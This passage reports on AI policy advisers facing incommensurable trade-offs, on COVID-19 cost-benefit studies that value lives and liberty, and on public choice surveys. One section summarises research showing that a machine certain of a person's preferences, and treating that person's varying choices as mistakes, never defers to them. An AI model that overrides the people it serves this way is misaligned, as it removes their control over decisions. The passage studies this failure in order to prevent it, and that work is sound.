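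Wang's argument is about systems that make decisions themselves, such as the planner in a self-driving car. Wang partly exempts language models, which predict text and so role-play a decision-maker without optimising over real policies, and grants that they can be good advisers. But Wang says nobody has shown that a language model can identify incommensurable options. Economic studies of these models assume that every pair of options is ranked or equal, and studies of dilemmas look for conflicts between principles, which amounts to checking that both options are on the frontier. Developers could in theory train a model to predict which choices people find hard, but they would need people who can reliably tell "neither is better" from "equally good" and "not sure", and Wang doubts they could find enough. A small panel of experts could make these distinctions but would lack democratic legitimacy.

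The limitation is less serious for policy advice than it first appears, because an official who sees the numbers for B and C can notice that the choice is hard. The adviser mainly has to avoid calling options with tied scores "equally good" or presenting F as a serious rival to C.

Wang also sketches a solution based on Hájek and Rabinowicz's image of a jury. The system would contain several scoring formulas, each with slightly different but exact weights from the permissible range. If all the formulas rank the same option first, the system outputs a preference for it. If they all score the options equally, it outputs indifference, and if their results conflict, it outputs a hard choice. Engineers also combine models in ensembles, but those usually combine results by vote, while Wang's proposal requires unanimity. The proposal also differs from robust optimisation, which guards against uncertainty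 about the correct weights, because Wang assumes that no single correct set exists.

Wang has not tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single formula. The ensemble weakens Wang's broader claim that AI systems designed as optimisers can't identify hard choices, since every member is an optimiser. Only systems with a single set of weights fail in this way. People still have to supply the range of weights, because the ensemble can work out which choices are hard given those weights but can't determine which weights are permissible.

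### What a system learns from forced choices

An argument from AI safety also favours letting people say that they can't rank two options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse a game between a person and a machine that tries to serve the person's goals. (Non-Archimedean utilities represent strict priorities, such as obeying a shutdown order before doing anything else.) The machine learns the person's goals from past choices and can then act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person.

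Deferring to a person makes sense if the person may know better. But if the machine is certain what the person wants and believes the person makes mistakes, it can only lose by deferring.

Suppose the person has two goals and must choose between incomparable options. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person weighs the goals a little differently each time, and so picks B on Monday and C on Friday. A machine that assumes one fixed set of weights will treat the reversal as a mistake, even though the person is rational. If the machine is also certain of its estimate, it never defers to the person.

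Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people may answer that they can't compare two options, deferring to a rational person is never a dominated choice. But if the person makes mistakes and the machine has no uncertainty, deferring is still the worse choice, so the machine also has to represent its own uncertainty. The proofs assume that the machine's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, which not everyone accepts as a description of good AI.

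An adviser has less opportunity to exclude people from the decision, since the minister makes it. The result matters more for how developers collect the data a system learns its weights from. If they ask officials to choose between B and C and allow no other answer, they will get one exact weight plus apparent errors, even from officials who have no exact weight.

The way they ask will also affect the answer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partly for $250,000. When people chose between the two, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another group filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 12% preferred the complete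 clean-up. An adviser trained on either set of answers would have an exact weight, but that weight would depend on how the question was asked.

### A shortlist from a range of weights

An adviser can use a range of weights and report which policies the range doesn't rule out. Suppose parliament lets v be anywhere from €2.5 million to €4 million and r anywhere from €0 to €20. The gap between two policies' scores changes linearly with each weight, so the adviser can tell whether one policy beats another throughout the range by checking only the four combinations of the lowest and highest values of v and r.

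B beats A at every corner. The closest result is at v = €2.5 million and r = €20, where B scores €37.5 billion and A €38 billion. B also beats E by at least €2.5 billion everywhere, and it dominates D. Whether B or C is better depends on the corner. C wins by €8 billion at v = €4 million and r = €0, while B wins by €10 billion at v = €2.5 million and r = €20. Only B and C can win, so the adviser returns both, along with where the answer changes. C is better if r is below about €3.33 when v is €2.5 million, or below about €13.33 when v is €4 million.

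This shortlist passes the small-improvement test. If C led to 2,900 deaths instead of 3,000, B would still be ahead by €9.75 billion with values of €2.5 million and €20, so the choice would remain open.

Even a version of C with no deaths would lose to B at that corner, by €40 billion to €37.5 billion. Most people would surely say that such a policy was better than B. If the minister agrees, parliament's range is too wide, and the adviser can narrow it. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start with every candidate set of preferences, discard those that contradict something the person has said, and count one option as "necessarily" preferred only if it is preferred under every remaining set. The minister's judgment rules out any r above about €15.80 when v is €2.5 million. B and C both stay on the shortlist, but the adviser has removed some of the weights by asking an easy question,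 and nobody has had to name a price for a life.

With more than two options, the designer also has to choose a rule for which policies stay on the list. The adviser could keep only the policies that rank first under at least one set of weights, or it could drop a policy only if a single rival beats it under every set. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) defines both rules for ranges of probabilities, and they also apply to weights.

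In parliament's range the two rules give the same answer. If r could go up to €40, they would differ over E. E never comes first, but no single rival beats it across the whole range, because it beats A at €4 million and €0 and beats B at €2.5 million and €40. A minister who minds the thirtieth day more than the first could sensibly choose E, so the more lenient rule, which keeps E, seems better for policy advice. Narrowing the range never makes the list longer under either rule, according to *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018).

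One more familiar way to present the same calculations is a full ranking under stated weights. At €3 million and €10, for example, the order is B, C, E, A, D. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses this kind of ranking to compare packages of rules for generative AI in the media, repeating it with different weights on harm reduction, cost and public priorities. A ranking is easy to read, but on its own it doesn't show that C would overtake B if r fell from €10 to €6.

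A sensitivity table shows this. Each cell below gives the winner and its lead over the runner-up in billions of euros.

| | v = €2.5m | v = €3m | v = €4m |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = €0 | C by 2 | C by 4 | C by 8 |
| r = €5 | B by 1 | C by 1 | C by 5 |
| r = €10 | B by 3.5 | B by 2 | C by 2 |
| r = €20 | B by 0.5 | B by 3 | B by 4 |

B and C win six cells each, but these counts shouldn't decide between them because they depend on which rows the table includes. Adding a row for €15 would give B three more wins without any change to the policies. The table also omits how many deaths and restricted days separate B from C, which the official needs to know to choose. The most useful page to give a minister is probably a shortlist with those numbers and the switching point, followed by the sensitivity table for anyone who wants to check.

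### Arguments for one answer and for several

Ministers can act faster on a single recommendation. Wang accepts that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its driver, and suggests worrying about hard choices mainly where decisions are infrequent and slow. Cabinets usually have some time to decide, but not always much. If infections double every five days and ministers spend ten days debating B and C, whichever policy they choose starts with four times as many infections.

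That is a good reason to settle the weights, or a default policy, before an epidemic starts, but not a reason to let the adviser settle them. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes cases where the user's weights are known before the computation, become known only afterwards, or never become explicit. A system can safely reduce everything to one score only when the weights are known beforehand, as they are for a government that has legislated v and r.

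Accountability can favour either form. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) treats weights as governance decisions that accountable authorities should document, approve and review. If a government does this, an auditor can recompute the recommendation and find out whether anyone tampered with it. A frontier makes it easier for a minister to hide their motives, because one who picks A to please friends in the restaurant trade can truthfully say that A is on the frontier. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring ministers to explain publicly what they gave up. A minister who chose A over B would have to say that they gave up 5,000 lives in return for €6 billion and 30 days per person.

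A fixed rate also makes decisions most consistent. A shared range wouldn't have stopped the health and transport ministries from wasting lives, because both of their rates were within it.

The main reason to show several options is transparency. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot has only one overall score, it can only explain that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451, which doesn't help its owner. If it scores each goal separately, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then argue that the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, or that such a small risk was worth taking.

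A citizen who disputes a school closure needs the same information. They may think the forecast of 4,000 lives saved is wrong, or they may accept it but think the benefit doesn't justify 60 more days of closure. No one can separate these two objections given only "C scores €2 billion worse than B".

Keeping outcomes separate also makes it easier to find good options. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used one combined score and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the goals and found some better policies, which engineers would miss if they stopped at the first acceptable result.

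The official may also know things that the adviser doesn't. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) shows that recommending a single action can fail when the person advised has private information, because that information may give them good reason to deviate. Suppose a minister knows that teachers are about to strike, so many children will be at home whatever the government does. C then has smaller drawbacks, compared with B, than the adviser assumed. The minister can correct the numbers in a frontier, but can only follow or ignore a recommendation to adopt B.

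But real frontiers can be too long to read. In Ceyhan's test problems with three goals and a limited budget, the frontier contained almost 5,000 options on average. Somebody has to shorten the list, and whoever does so gains some of the influence the frontier was supposed to leave with the official.

Ceyhan's own system lets a user ask for options one at a time in ordinary language, and a language model turns each request into weights or priorities. Ceyhan tested it with another language model playing a user with hidden preferences. Sessions covered only five to seven options on average, against roughly nine to 25 with older methods. On the three-goal problems, 1 of 30 sessions found the best option, or 9 of 30 when sessions had to run for at least 15 rounds. The misses were usually small, but all these results come from simulated users.

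The language model can also mistranslate a user's request. In a trial on food deliveries, a user asked three times for the lowest possible delivery delay. Each time, the model put a heavy weight on delay instead of giving it strict priority, and it changed method only when the user named the right one. The error had little effect, since the delay stayed at 285 minutes. But a health minister who asks to "keep deaths as low as possible" could get a policy that trades deaths for income at a rate the minister never saw. Ceyhan's system displays the weights it has chosen, so the user can at least object to them.

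### Who picks the outcomes, policies and range

Both forms of advice depend on choices made before the computation begins. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), stakeholders weigh six outcomes of a system for allocating donor hearts, which clinical experts helped choose, and a computer finds a policy that fits their values. A patient who cares about something else can't express it through the weights, however carefully the researchers ask. Ceyhan acknowledges the same gap, since the system is built on the assumption that its goals are the right ones and has no way to identify missing ones.

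The result depends just as much on which policies are on the list. If the modellers had never simulated B, the adviser would apply parliament's range of weights to the other four and return A, C and E. Two of those three rank below B under every permissible set of weights, but the minister would have no way of knowing that.

The range of weights may be the easiest place to steer the result, because small changes to it look technical. If r is limited to between €0 and €3, C always wins and the shortlist becomes a single recommendation. With an upper limit of €20 the shortlist is B and C, and with €22 it also includes A, which has four times as many deaths as C. Spizzirri objects that assigning weights suppresses incommensurability arbitrarily. This objection is fair for one exact pair of weights but weaker for a range, because B beats A for every pair that parliament allowed. It still applies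 to the limits of the range, which are hard to justify exactly. An adviser can at least report how far each limit would have to move to change the shortlist, so that a minister who sees only B and C also learns that raising the upper limit by less than €2 would have added A.

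## Valuing lives in cost-benefit studies of COVID-19

Setting a weight on deaths, or even a range of weights, requires deciding what avoiding one death is worth. Economists already had several methods for this, and in 2020 they used them to judge whether COVID-19 restrictions were worth the cost, with conflicting results. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* (Iwamoto, 2021) reviewed studies of the 2020 lockdowns and found that, in the American studies alone, the value of avoiding one death ranged from $338,000 to $10 million. An AI adviser that took its weights from this literature could recommend opposite policies depending on which study it used.

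### How economists value a death

Most estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal accident each year and pays $1,000 a year more. If a worker is only just willing to take the riskier job, the VSL is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. Other researchers ask people in surveys what they would pay for a lower risk, or look at what people spend on safer cars.

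Wage studies are a poor basis for valuing lives in cost-benefit studies of COVID-19. Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2020), in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, point out that the studies behind official US values for a statistical life mostly cover working adults and leave out the elderly. But people aged 65 and over accounted for 81% of US deaths from the disease up to the end of May 2020.

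One response is to value years of life instead of deaths. Robinson and colleagues start from the central VSL of the US Department of Health and Human Services, $10.63 million in 2019 dollars, and treat it as the value for a 40-year-old. They divide it by that person's remaining life expectancy, which is about 23 years after discounting future years at 3% a year, to get $455,484 per life year. They then value each death at that amount times the discounted years the victim would have had left. They use this method but don't endorse it because neither theory nor evidence supports its assumption that a life year is worth the same to everyone.

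QALYs also adjust for the quality of those years, with the troubling side effect that extending the life of someone with a disability counts for less than extending the life of someone in good health (Adler, Bradley and colleagues, 2023, *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a Pandemic*). NICE's threshold also differs in kind from a VSL. *When to Release the Lockdown?* (Layard, Clark and colleagues, 2020) notes that the threshold reflects the National Health Service's budget, not what people would pay for a year of health. The paper cites UK Treasury guidance for a value without a budget constraint, which was £60,000 per QALY in 2020.

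Layard and colleagues use a broader unit, the wellbeing-year. It equals one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Average satisfaction in the UK is about 7.5, so they count each lost year of life as 7.5 wellbeing-years. The unit also covers harms that QALYs mostly leave out, such as losing a job. To convert it into money, they use research suggesting that 1% more income raises satisfaction by 0.002 points. For someone earning £20,000, 1% is £200, so a full point is worth £100,000 and a year of life £750,000.

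The methods value the deaths of a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old very differently:

| Method | 30-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| One VSL for everyone | $10.63 million | $10.63 million |
| VSL that peaks in middle age | $8.50 million | $8.15 million |
| Constant value per life year | $11.76 million | $3.72 million |
| QALYs at £30,000 each | £1.35 million | £210,000 |
| Wellbeing-years at £100,000 each | £37.5 million | £7.5 million |

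The dollar figures come from Robinson and colleagues and are for people aged 25 to 34 and 75 to 84. The sterling figures are undiscounted and assume that the younger person would have lived another 50 years at 90% of full health and the older person another 10 years at 70%.

Governments have found it hard to adjust for age in public. The US Environmental Protection Agency once lowered its VSL by 37% for people aged 65 and over in an analysis of an air pollution plan. Conversable Economist's *Putting monetary values on health costs of coronavirus* (2021) reprints an account of the outcry, which included the headline "What's a Granny Worth?" The agency abandoned the discount. Robinson and colleagues attribute part of such opposition to people misunderstanding what a VSL is. But the objection doesn't rest only on a mistake, because a government that uses the lower figure will still do less to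 protect old people.

In 2020 most US agencies used the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for all ages. The health, environment and transport departments each used a VSL of around $10 million in 2019 dollars. The health department recommended testing an age adjustment when a policy mainly affected the very old or the very young.

### What the early studies concluded

In March 2020, *Does Social Distancing Matter?* (Greenstone and Nigam 2020) estimated that social distancing in the United States would save 1.7 million lives compared with an Imperial College London scenario in which nobody tried to slow the disease. Keeping intensive care units from being overwhelmed accounted for 630,000 of those lives. The paper applied a separate value of a statistical life (VSL) to each of nine age groups, as the economics site ProMarket explains, and put the total benefit at about $8 trillion, or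 $60,000 per household. This is an average of roughly $4.5 million per life saved. The paper did not estimate what distancing would cost, so its benefit figure alone can't show that distancing was worthwhile.

Linda Thunström and colleagues estimated the benefit and cost of distancing compared with no mitigation. They estimated that distancing would save 1.24 million American lives, a benefit of $12.4 trillion at $10 million per life. It would also cost $7.2 trillion in lost GDP, because the recession would be deep with distancing and milder without it. The net benefit was therefore $5.2 trillion. They calculated that the benefit would equal the cost at a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $5.85 million. Robinson and colleagues later reworked the calculation.

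In *Stay at Home, Protect the National Health Service, Save Lives*, Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020) reached the opposite conclusion about the UK lockdown from March to June. They assumed that it prevented between 20,000 and 440,000 deaths. The upper figure is Imperial College's forecast of 500,000 deaths without any change in behaviour, minus the 60,000 excess deaths that occurred. They valued each life saved at 5 or 10 QALYs, at £30,000 per QALY, and added £20,000 for hospital costs and lasting illness avoided. They considered economic losses of between 9% and 25% of a year's GDP.

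The lockdown's costs exceeded its benefits even under the most favourable combination of assumptions. With 440,000 deaths prevented and 10 QALYs gained per death prevented, the benefit is £141 billion, compared with a cost of 9% of GDP, or about £200 billion. Miles and colleagues considered 5 QALYs more realistic because many victims had diabetes, heart disease or other serious conditions, which reduces the benefit to £75 billion. Even at £35,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's current range, the benefit in the most favourable case is only £163 billion.

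Layard and colleagues asked the narrower question of when the UK should end its lockdown. For each month from May to August 2020, they compared ending it at the start of the month with waiting another month. They assumed that each month of waiting would prevent about 35,000 deaths and that each death prevented would add six years of life. They valued this benefit at 1.575 million wellbeing-years a month and weighed it against lost income, unemployment, worse mental health, falling confidence in government and missed schooling. They also counted the lockdown's other benefits, such as fewer road deaths and cleaner air.

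Layard and colleagues estimated that waiting beyond 1 May to end the lockdown was better than ending it then by 270,000 wellbeing-years. By 1 June, ending it was slightly better than waiting, by 10,000 wellbeing-years, and by 1 August the case for ending it was much stronger. They concluded that mid-June would be about right but called their numbers purely illustrative.

Small changes in their assumptions move the date by a month. If the victims would have lived five more years instead of six, the options on 1 May are almost equal. The result also depends on the zero point of the scale. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* treats a satisfaction score of 2 as the level at which people are indifferent between living and not living, so a healthy year at a score of 8 counts for 6 wellbeing-years. With that value for each lost year, ending the lockdown on 1 May is better by about 45,000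 wellbeing-years. Layard and colleagues knew about this alternative and chose the higher value to give deaths adequate weight, which is a defensible moral choice.

### One policy under three values

Robinson and colleagues tested how much the treatment of age matters by applying three methods to the same US death figures. A single VSL for everyone gives $10.63 million per COVID-19 death. A VSL that peaks in middle age gives an average of $8.31 million, and a constant value per life year gives $4.47 million.

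They then recalculated the benefits in the study by Thunström and colleagues, using the same forecast of deaths and estimate of lost GDP each time. The benefits are $13.2 trillion with the single VSL and $10.3 trillion with the VSL that peaks in middle age, both more than the $7.2 trillion cost of distancing. With the constant value per life year, the benefits fall to $5.5 trillion, and distancing becomes a net loss of about $1.7 trillion.

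The $8.31 million figure depends heavily on modeling choices. It comes from research by Joseph Aldy and Kip Viscusi, who fitted two models to the same data on American workers. One compares workers of different ages directly, and the other also corrects for their year of birth. The direct comparison would have given an average of $4.18 million per COVID-19 death, which is below the break-even value of $5.85 million. Robinson and colleagues sensibly prefer the corrected version because people born in different years have different lifetime incomes. But the data stop at age 62. Most of the deaths in their calculation were of people older than that, for whom they assumed that the value stays level.

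The method of valuing lives doesn't always decide the result. Robinson and colleagues also reworked a study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which a uniform lockdown saved 8.7 million American lives at a cost of $2.15 trillion. The benefits were at least 18 times the costs under all three methods. Acemoglu and colleagues predicted seven times as many lives saved as Thunström and colleagues did, so the choice of VSL hardly mattered.

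### How many deaths restrictions prevented

Cost-benefit studies have to estimate what would have happened without restrictions, and many assume that people would have carried on as normal. *Are We Better-Off?*, a study of Australia's lockdown, warns that such "do-nothing" comparisons greatly inflate the benefits. People who hear that hospitals are filling up stay home without being ordered to, and governments have other measures available. The Cato Institute's *Balancing Tradeoffs between Liberties and Lives* goes further and argues that voluntary distancing affected infections and the economy much more than policy did.

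Voluntary caution affects estimates of both the benefits and the costs of a lockdown. If people would have avoided restaurants anyway, a closure order neither saved those diners' lives nor cost the owners that income. Miles and colleagues allowed for this in their lowest cost estimate by attributing only about two-thirds of the fall in GDP to the lockdown. They made no such allowance in their upper figure of 440,000 lives saved, which is one reason they doubted it.

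Hospital capacity can also reverse the result. *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19* compares UK lockdowns of different lengths, measuring the benefits in QALYs and hospital costs saved. If hospital capacity is unlimited, the costs of a lockdown of any length exceed its benefits. If capacity is limited, the average net benefit is positive for a lockdown ending at any time between November 2020 and October 2021. The value of a QALY is the same in both cases, so this disagreement could not be settled by a moral argument about the worth of a life, but better information about hospital capacity would help.

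The end date of a study's calculation also matters. Miles and colleagues considered whether to continue strict measures for 13 weeks from July 2020. In one of their scenarios for rapid easing, weekly deaths grew by 15% a week. By the end of the 13 weeks they would be about six times as high as at the start and still rising, but the calculation leaves out later deaths. Kent (2020), in *Counting the costs of COVID-19*, criticised the analysis and argued for counting the value of future treatments. Someone who avoids infection in July may catch the disease the next spring, when doctors can treat it better, or may have been vaccinated by then.

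Iwamoto's review helps separate these disagreements from disagreements about the value of a life. It covers four US studies, by Thunström and colleagues, James Broughel and Michael Kotrous, Anna Scherbina, and James Doti. It also covers two UK studies, by Miles and colleagues and by Robert Rowthorn and Jan Maciejowski. For each, Iwamoto compared the cost per death prevented with the value the researchers placed on preventing a death. A lockdown passes the cost-benefit test if the value is higher than the cost.

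| Study | Cost per death prevented | Value placed on a death |
|---|---|---|
| Broughel and Kotrous (US) | $228,000 | $338,000 |
| Scherbina (US) | $726,000 | $5.6 million |
| Doti (US) | $1.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Thunström and colleagues (US) | $5.8 million | $10 million |
| Rowthorn and Maciejowski (UK) | £187,000 | £2 million |
| Miles and colleagues (UK) | £454,000 | £300,000 |

Iwamoto concludes that estimates of costs and of deaths prevented are fairly stable, while the values placed on a death vary widely and are probably too high. The first claim holds only if we exclude Thunström and colleagues, whose estimated cost per death is 25 times that of Broughel and Kotrous. Unlike most of the others, Thunström and colleagues included GDP losses for years into the future.

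The two UK studies differ in more than the value they use for preventing a death. At Rowthorn and Maciejowski's £2 million, the lockdown that Miles and colleagues studied would easily pass a cost-benefit test in its most favourable version. But Rowthorn and Maciejowski's lockdown would pass even at £300,000. The studies have similar numbers of deaths prevented per thousand people, 5.7 and 6.6, but the cost per person is £1,060 in Rowthorn and Maciejowski's study and £2,986 in Miles and colleagues'. Much of the conflict between the studies therefore comes from a third disagreement, about how much economic damage the restrictions caused.

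### Miles's lockdown at Layard's value of a life year

Miles and colleagues value a QALY at £30,000, and Layard and colleagues value it at £750,000. We can change only this value in the Miles calculation and keep its other inputs, which are a cost of £200 billion, 5 QALYs per death and £20,000 of hospital and other health costs.

| Deaths prevented | Benefit at £30,000 per QALY | Benefit at £750,000 per QALY |
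|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | £3 billion | £75 billion |
| 100,000 | £17 billion | £377 billion |
| 440,000 | £75 billion | £1,659 billion |

At £30,000, the lockdown would have had to prevent about 1.2 million deaths to break even, more than twice the number that Imperial College forecast without any restrictions. Epidemiologists' disagreement about the true number therefore doesn't affect whether the benefits exceeded the costs. At £750,000, the lockdown breaks even at about 53,000 deaths, so the result depends on which epidemiological estimate is right.

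This swap makes the lockdown look better than it should, because Layard and colleagues also count harms that don't appear in GDP. In their figures for May, lost income makes up only 48 of the 161 units of harm from staying locked down, less than unemployment does. If the other harms grew in proportion, the £200 billion would become about £670 billion and the break-even point would rise to about 178,000 deaths. This estimate is rough, but it shows why an adviser shouldn't combine the value of a life from one study with the list of costs from another.

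Layard and colleagues defend their high value partly by citing public support for the lockdown. They calculate that at £25,000 per QALY, preventing 250,000 deaths would have been worth less than £40 billion, far below the lockdown's cost. Since the public supported it anyway, they infer that people value life more highly than NICE does. But people might have supported it because they feared for their own families, underestimated the cost, expected someone else to pay or overestimated the number of deaths it would prevent. Miles and colleagues reply that the same rule should apply to COVID-19 as to cancer or heart disease, where the health service turns down treatments that cost too much. That consistency matters within a fixed health budget, but it is less clear that a threshold designed for that budget should apply to a national lockdown, whose cost falls on the whole economy.

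An adviser can avoid choosing a value for a life by reporting the break-even point, as Thunström and colleagues did with their $5.85 million. Some policy comparisons don't need a value. *Vaccinations versus Lockdowns to Prevent COVID-19 Mortality* estimates that Israel's first two national lockdowns cost between $3.1 million and $10.6 million per death prevented, while its main vaccination campaign cost about $61,000. Where vaccines are available, an official doesn't need to value a life to see that they should come first. But Israel had no vaccine when it imposed those lockdowns, and its government still had to decide whether $10 million per death prevented was too much. Some epidemic modellers also leave this decision to officials by tracing the trade-off frontier.

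### Adler's case against the VSL

Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, thinks economists should stop using the VSL for such decisions. His *Rethinking Benefit-Cost Analysis for COVID-19* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) starts from the usual justification for cost-benefit analysis, the Kaldor-Hicks test. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do.

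The value of a statistical life (VSL) matches what people would pay to reduce their risk of death only when the change in risk is small. Adler imagines a 50-year-old who earns $60,000 a year, has a VSL of $9 million and faces an extra 1% risk of death from the pandemic. Multiplying the VSL by the extra risk gives a value of $90,000 for removing it. But Adler calculates that this person would pay only $47,000, because each further dollar is harder to give up than the last.

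In a simulated population based on US data, the error led VSL-based analysis to rate every level of distancing, up to one that cost 80% of GDP, as better than none. But any policy that cost 37% of GDP or more failed the Kaldor-Hicks test, which was supposed to justify the analysis.

Adler's other main objection concerns income. Rich people will pay more for the same safety because an extra dollar matters less to them. If analysts use each person's own VSL, saving a rich person counts for more than saving a poor one. If they use the average, the figure doesn't match what each person would pay. Someone with a VSL of $5 million would pay $50 to cut a risk by 1 in 100,000, but analysts using an average VSL of $10 million would value that cut at $100. If that person also has to bear the cost of the policy, it may pass the analysis even though it makes them worse off by their own standards.

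Adler would use a social welfare function, which combines everyone's estimated wellbeing into one score. A utilitarian version adds the wellbeing up, and a prioritarian version gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Adler and colleagues illustrate one way to measure wellbeing with an imaginary man who will earn $70,000 a year and die at 65. If he would be equally happy to live in good health to 100 on $40,000 a year, they set his wellbeing at $40,000. An analyst can estimate such a figure for each group under each policy, then combine the figures. *Social welfare functions and health policy* describes this approach's counterpart to the VSL, the "social value of risk reduction", which is how much the overall score rises when one person's risk falls slightly.

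In Adler's simulation, the recommended distancing was considerably less strict under both versions than under the VSL. Both still produce a single score, so they don't avoid the problem of incommensurable options. Someone has to decide how much extra weight to give the worse off. Adler and colleagues consider it an advantage that the analyst makes this choice openly, whereas it is hidden in an average VSL.

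Lisa Robinson gives a qualified defence of the VSL in The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life*. The method respects people's own judgement of what safety is worth to them. Robinson agrees that an average can hide unfairness, but would add a separate analysis of who gains and who loses, which would also help show the need for unemployment assistance. Robinson also recommends reporting the break-even VSL, since in some cases no plausible value would change the result.

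Another defense of the VSL, *COVID VSLs and the Undervaluation of Pandemic Risk* (2020), from the same series in The Regulatory Review, argues that standard VSLs undervalue COVID-19 risks but can serve as a starting point. Wage studies mostly concern sudden fatal injuries, while people with COVID-19 may spend weeks struggling to breathe before they die. Robinson and colleagues cite research suggesting that dread, uncertainty and lack of control could as much as double the VSL. They also accept that large risks and falling incomes lower it, and don't claim to know the net effect.

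Adler's point about large risks is most damaging to studies that compare doing nothing with nationwide distancing. It matters less for the decisions governments faced every few weeks. The 35,000 deaths a month in Layard and colleagues' calculation amount to an average risk of about 1 in 1,900 for each person in the UK, which is much closer to the risks in wage studies. The objection about income applies equally to small and large decisions.

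### Schooling, later illness and liberty

Deaths and GDP dominate most of these calculations because researchers had figures for them. Layard and colleagues were unusual in counting lost schooling, but they did so crudely. They assumed that schooling is worth twice what the UK spends on it and that pupils still got half the benefit at home. On those assumptions, a month of closed schools meant a loss of 52,000 wellbeing-years, about 3% of their figure for deaths. Miles and colleagues mentioned harm to education that could last for decades but gave it no value. In *Is physical distancing worth it, given its tremendous costs to the economy?*, Thunström and Newbold (2020) wrote in December that the effects on children's learning were still largely unknown.

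Counting later illness generally strengthens the case for restrictions. Broughel and Kotrous included lasting symptoms and lost quality of life, as did Scherbina. Iwamoto reports that prevented deaths made up only about half the total benefit in Broughel and Kotrous's study. Miles and colleagues counted lasting harm only among survivors of intensive care, at £9,000 per death prevented. Greenstone and Nigam counted only deaths, so their $8 trillion estimate omits lung damage among survivors.

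None of the main studies valued liberty separately. Layard and colleagues captured part of the loss of liberty through loneliness and mental illness, but someone who stays cheerful through a curfew has still lost the freedom to go out. The Cato Institute argues that this loss is probably large.

Suppose the distancing policy analyzed by Thunström and colleagues lasted 100 days and restricted all 328 million Americans. Their figures imply that its benefits would exceed its costs only if sparing one person one restricted day was worth less than about $160. With the VSL that peaks in middle age, the limit falls to about $95, and with a constant value per life year the policy fails even if lost liberty is given no value. Researchers can estimate the value of mortality risk from the higher wages paid for dangerous work, but no one is paid extra to live under a curfew, so to value restricted days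 they have to ask people what payment they would accept.

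## Surveys of what the public would trade

A discrete choice experiment asks people to choose between two policies, which most people can do, though hardly anyone can say how many restricted days would be worth one avoided death. Researchers describe each policy by its outcomes and change the numbers from one pair to the next. They then calculate the weights for each outcome that best explain people's choices.

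Suppose a survey in a country of 10 million people offers a choice between a mild policy and a strict one that leads to 2,000 fewer deaths. 60% of people choose the strict policy when it means 30 more restricted days per person, and 40% when it means 60 more. The standard model, the logit, gives each policy a weighted sum of its deaths and restricted days, and assumes that the logarithm of the odds of choosing one policy over another equals the difference between their sums. The log odds of choosing the strict policy are 0.41 with 30 extra days and −0.41 with 60, so 30 extra days lower the log odds by 0.81, or 0.027 a day. With no extra days, the log odds would be 0.41 + 0.81 = 1.22, which is the weight on 2,000 deaths. Dividing 1.22 by 0.027 gives 45, so 2,000 deaths count as much as 45 restricted days for everyone, or 225,000 person-days per death.

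At 45 days the model predicts an even split. This could mean that everyone is torn, or that half the country is sure of one answer and half is sure of the other. A single set of weights can't distinguish these two cases.

### Deaths against income and schooling

For *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020) surveyed about 1,000 Dutch adults on 22 April 2020, at the height of the national argument about when to end the lockdown. Each person chose nine times between two ways of easing the lockdown. The options differed in deaths, lasting physical injuries, lasting mental injuries, children with lasting educational setbacks, households with a large and lasting loss of income, a one-off tax, and the workload in hospitals.

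To avoid one death, the average respondent would accept 18 more children with lasting setbacks, or 77 more households losing over 15% of their income for more than three years. Measured in tax, they would accept about €2.3 million in total across all Dutch households for each death avoided, close to the €2.6 million that the Dutch roads authority uses.

Chorus and colleagues also fitted a model with three groups of respondents, each with its own weights. Dividing one published weight by another gives very different trade-off rates for the three groups.

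| Share of sample | Tax accepted per death avoided | Children with setbacks accepted per death avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | €0.2 million | 6 |
| 29% | €3.5 million | 12 |
| 51% | €7.7 million | 61 |

The smallest group cared strongly about tax, and the weight it gave to deaths was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older people were over-represented in this group, although the virus was most dangerous to them. None of the three groups has a rate near the average of €2.3 million. The average also depends on the method of calculation, since using a single set of weights for everybody gives 18 children per death, while averaging the three groups' rates gives about 36.

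The survey did not estimate how much respondents valued liberty, because it described each policy package only by its effects and not by whether it would keep them at home.

### Attempts to price liberty

A US survey came closer by including the date when nonessential businesses could reopen. *Willingness to Accept Trade-Offs Among COVID-19 Cases, Social-Distancing Restrictions, and Economic Impact* (2020) reports the choices 5,953 adults made in May 2020. The other outcomes were the share of Americans infected by the end of the year, the years until the economy recovered, and the share of households in poverty. Because the survey listed economic harm separately, the weight respondents gave to the reopening date should partly reflect how much they valued freedom.

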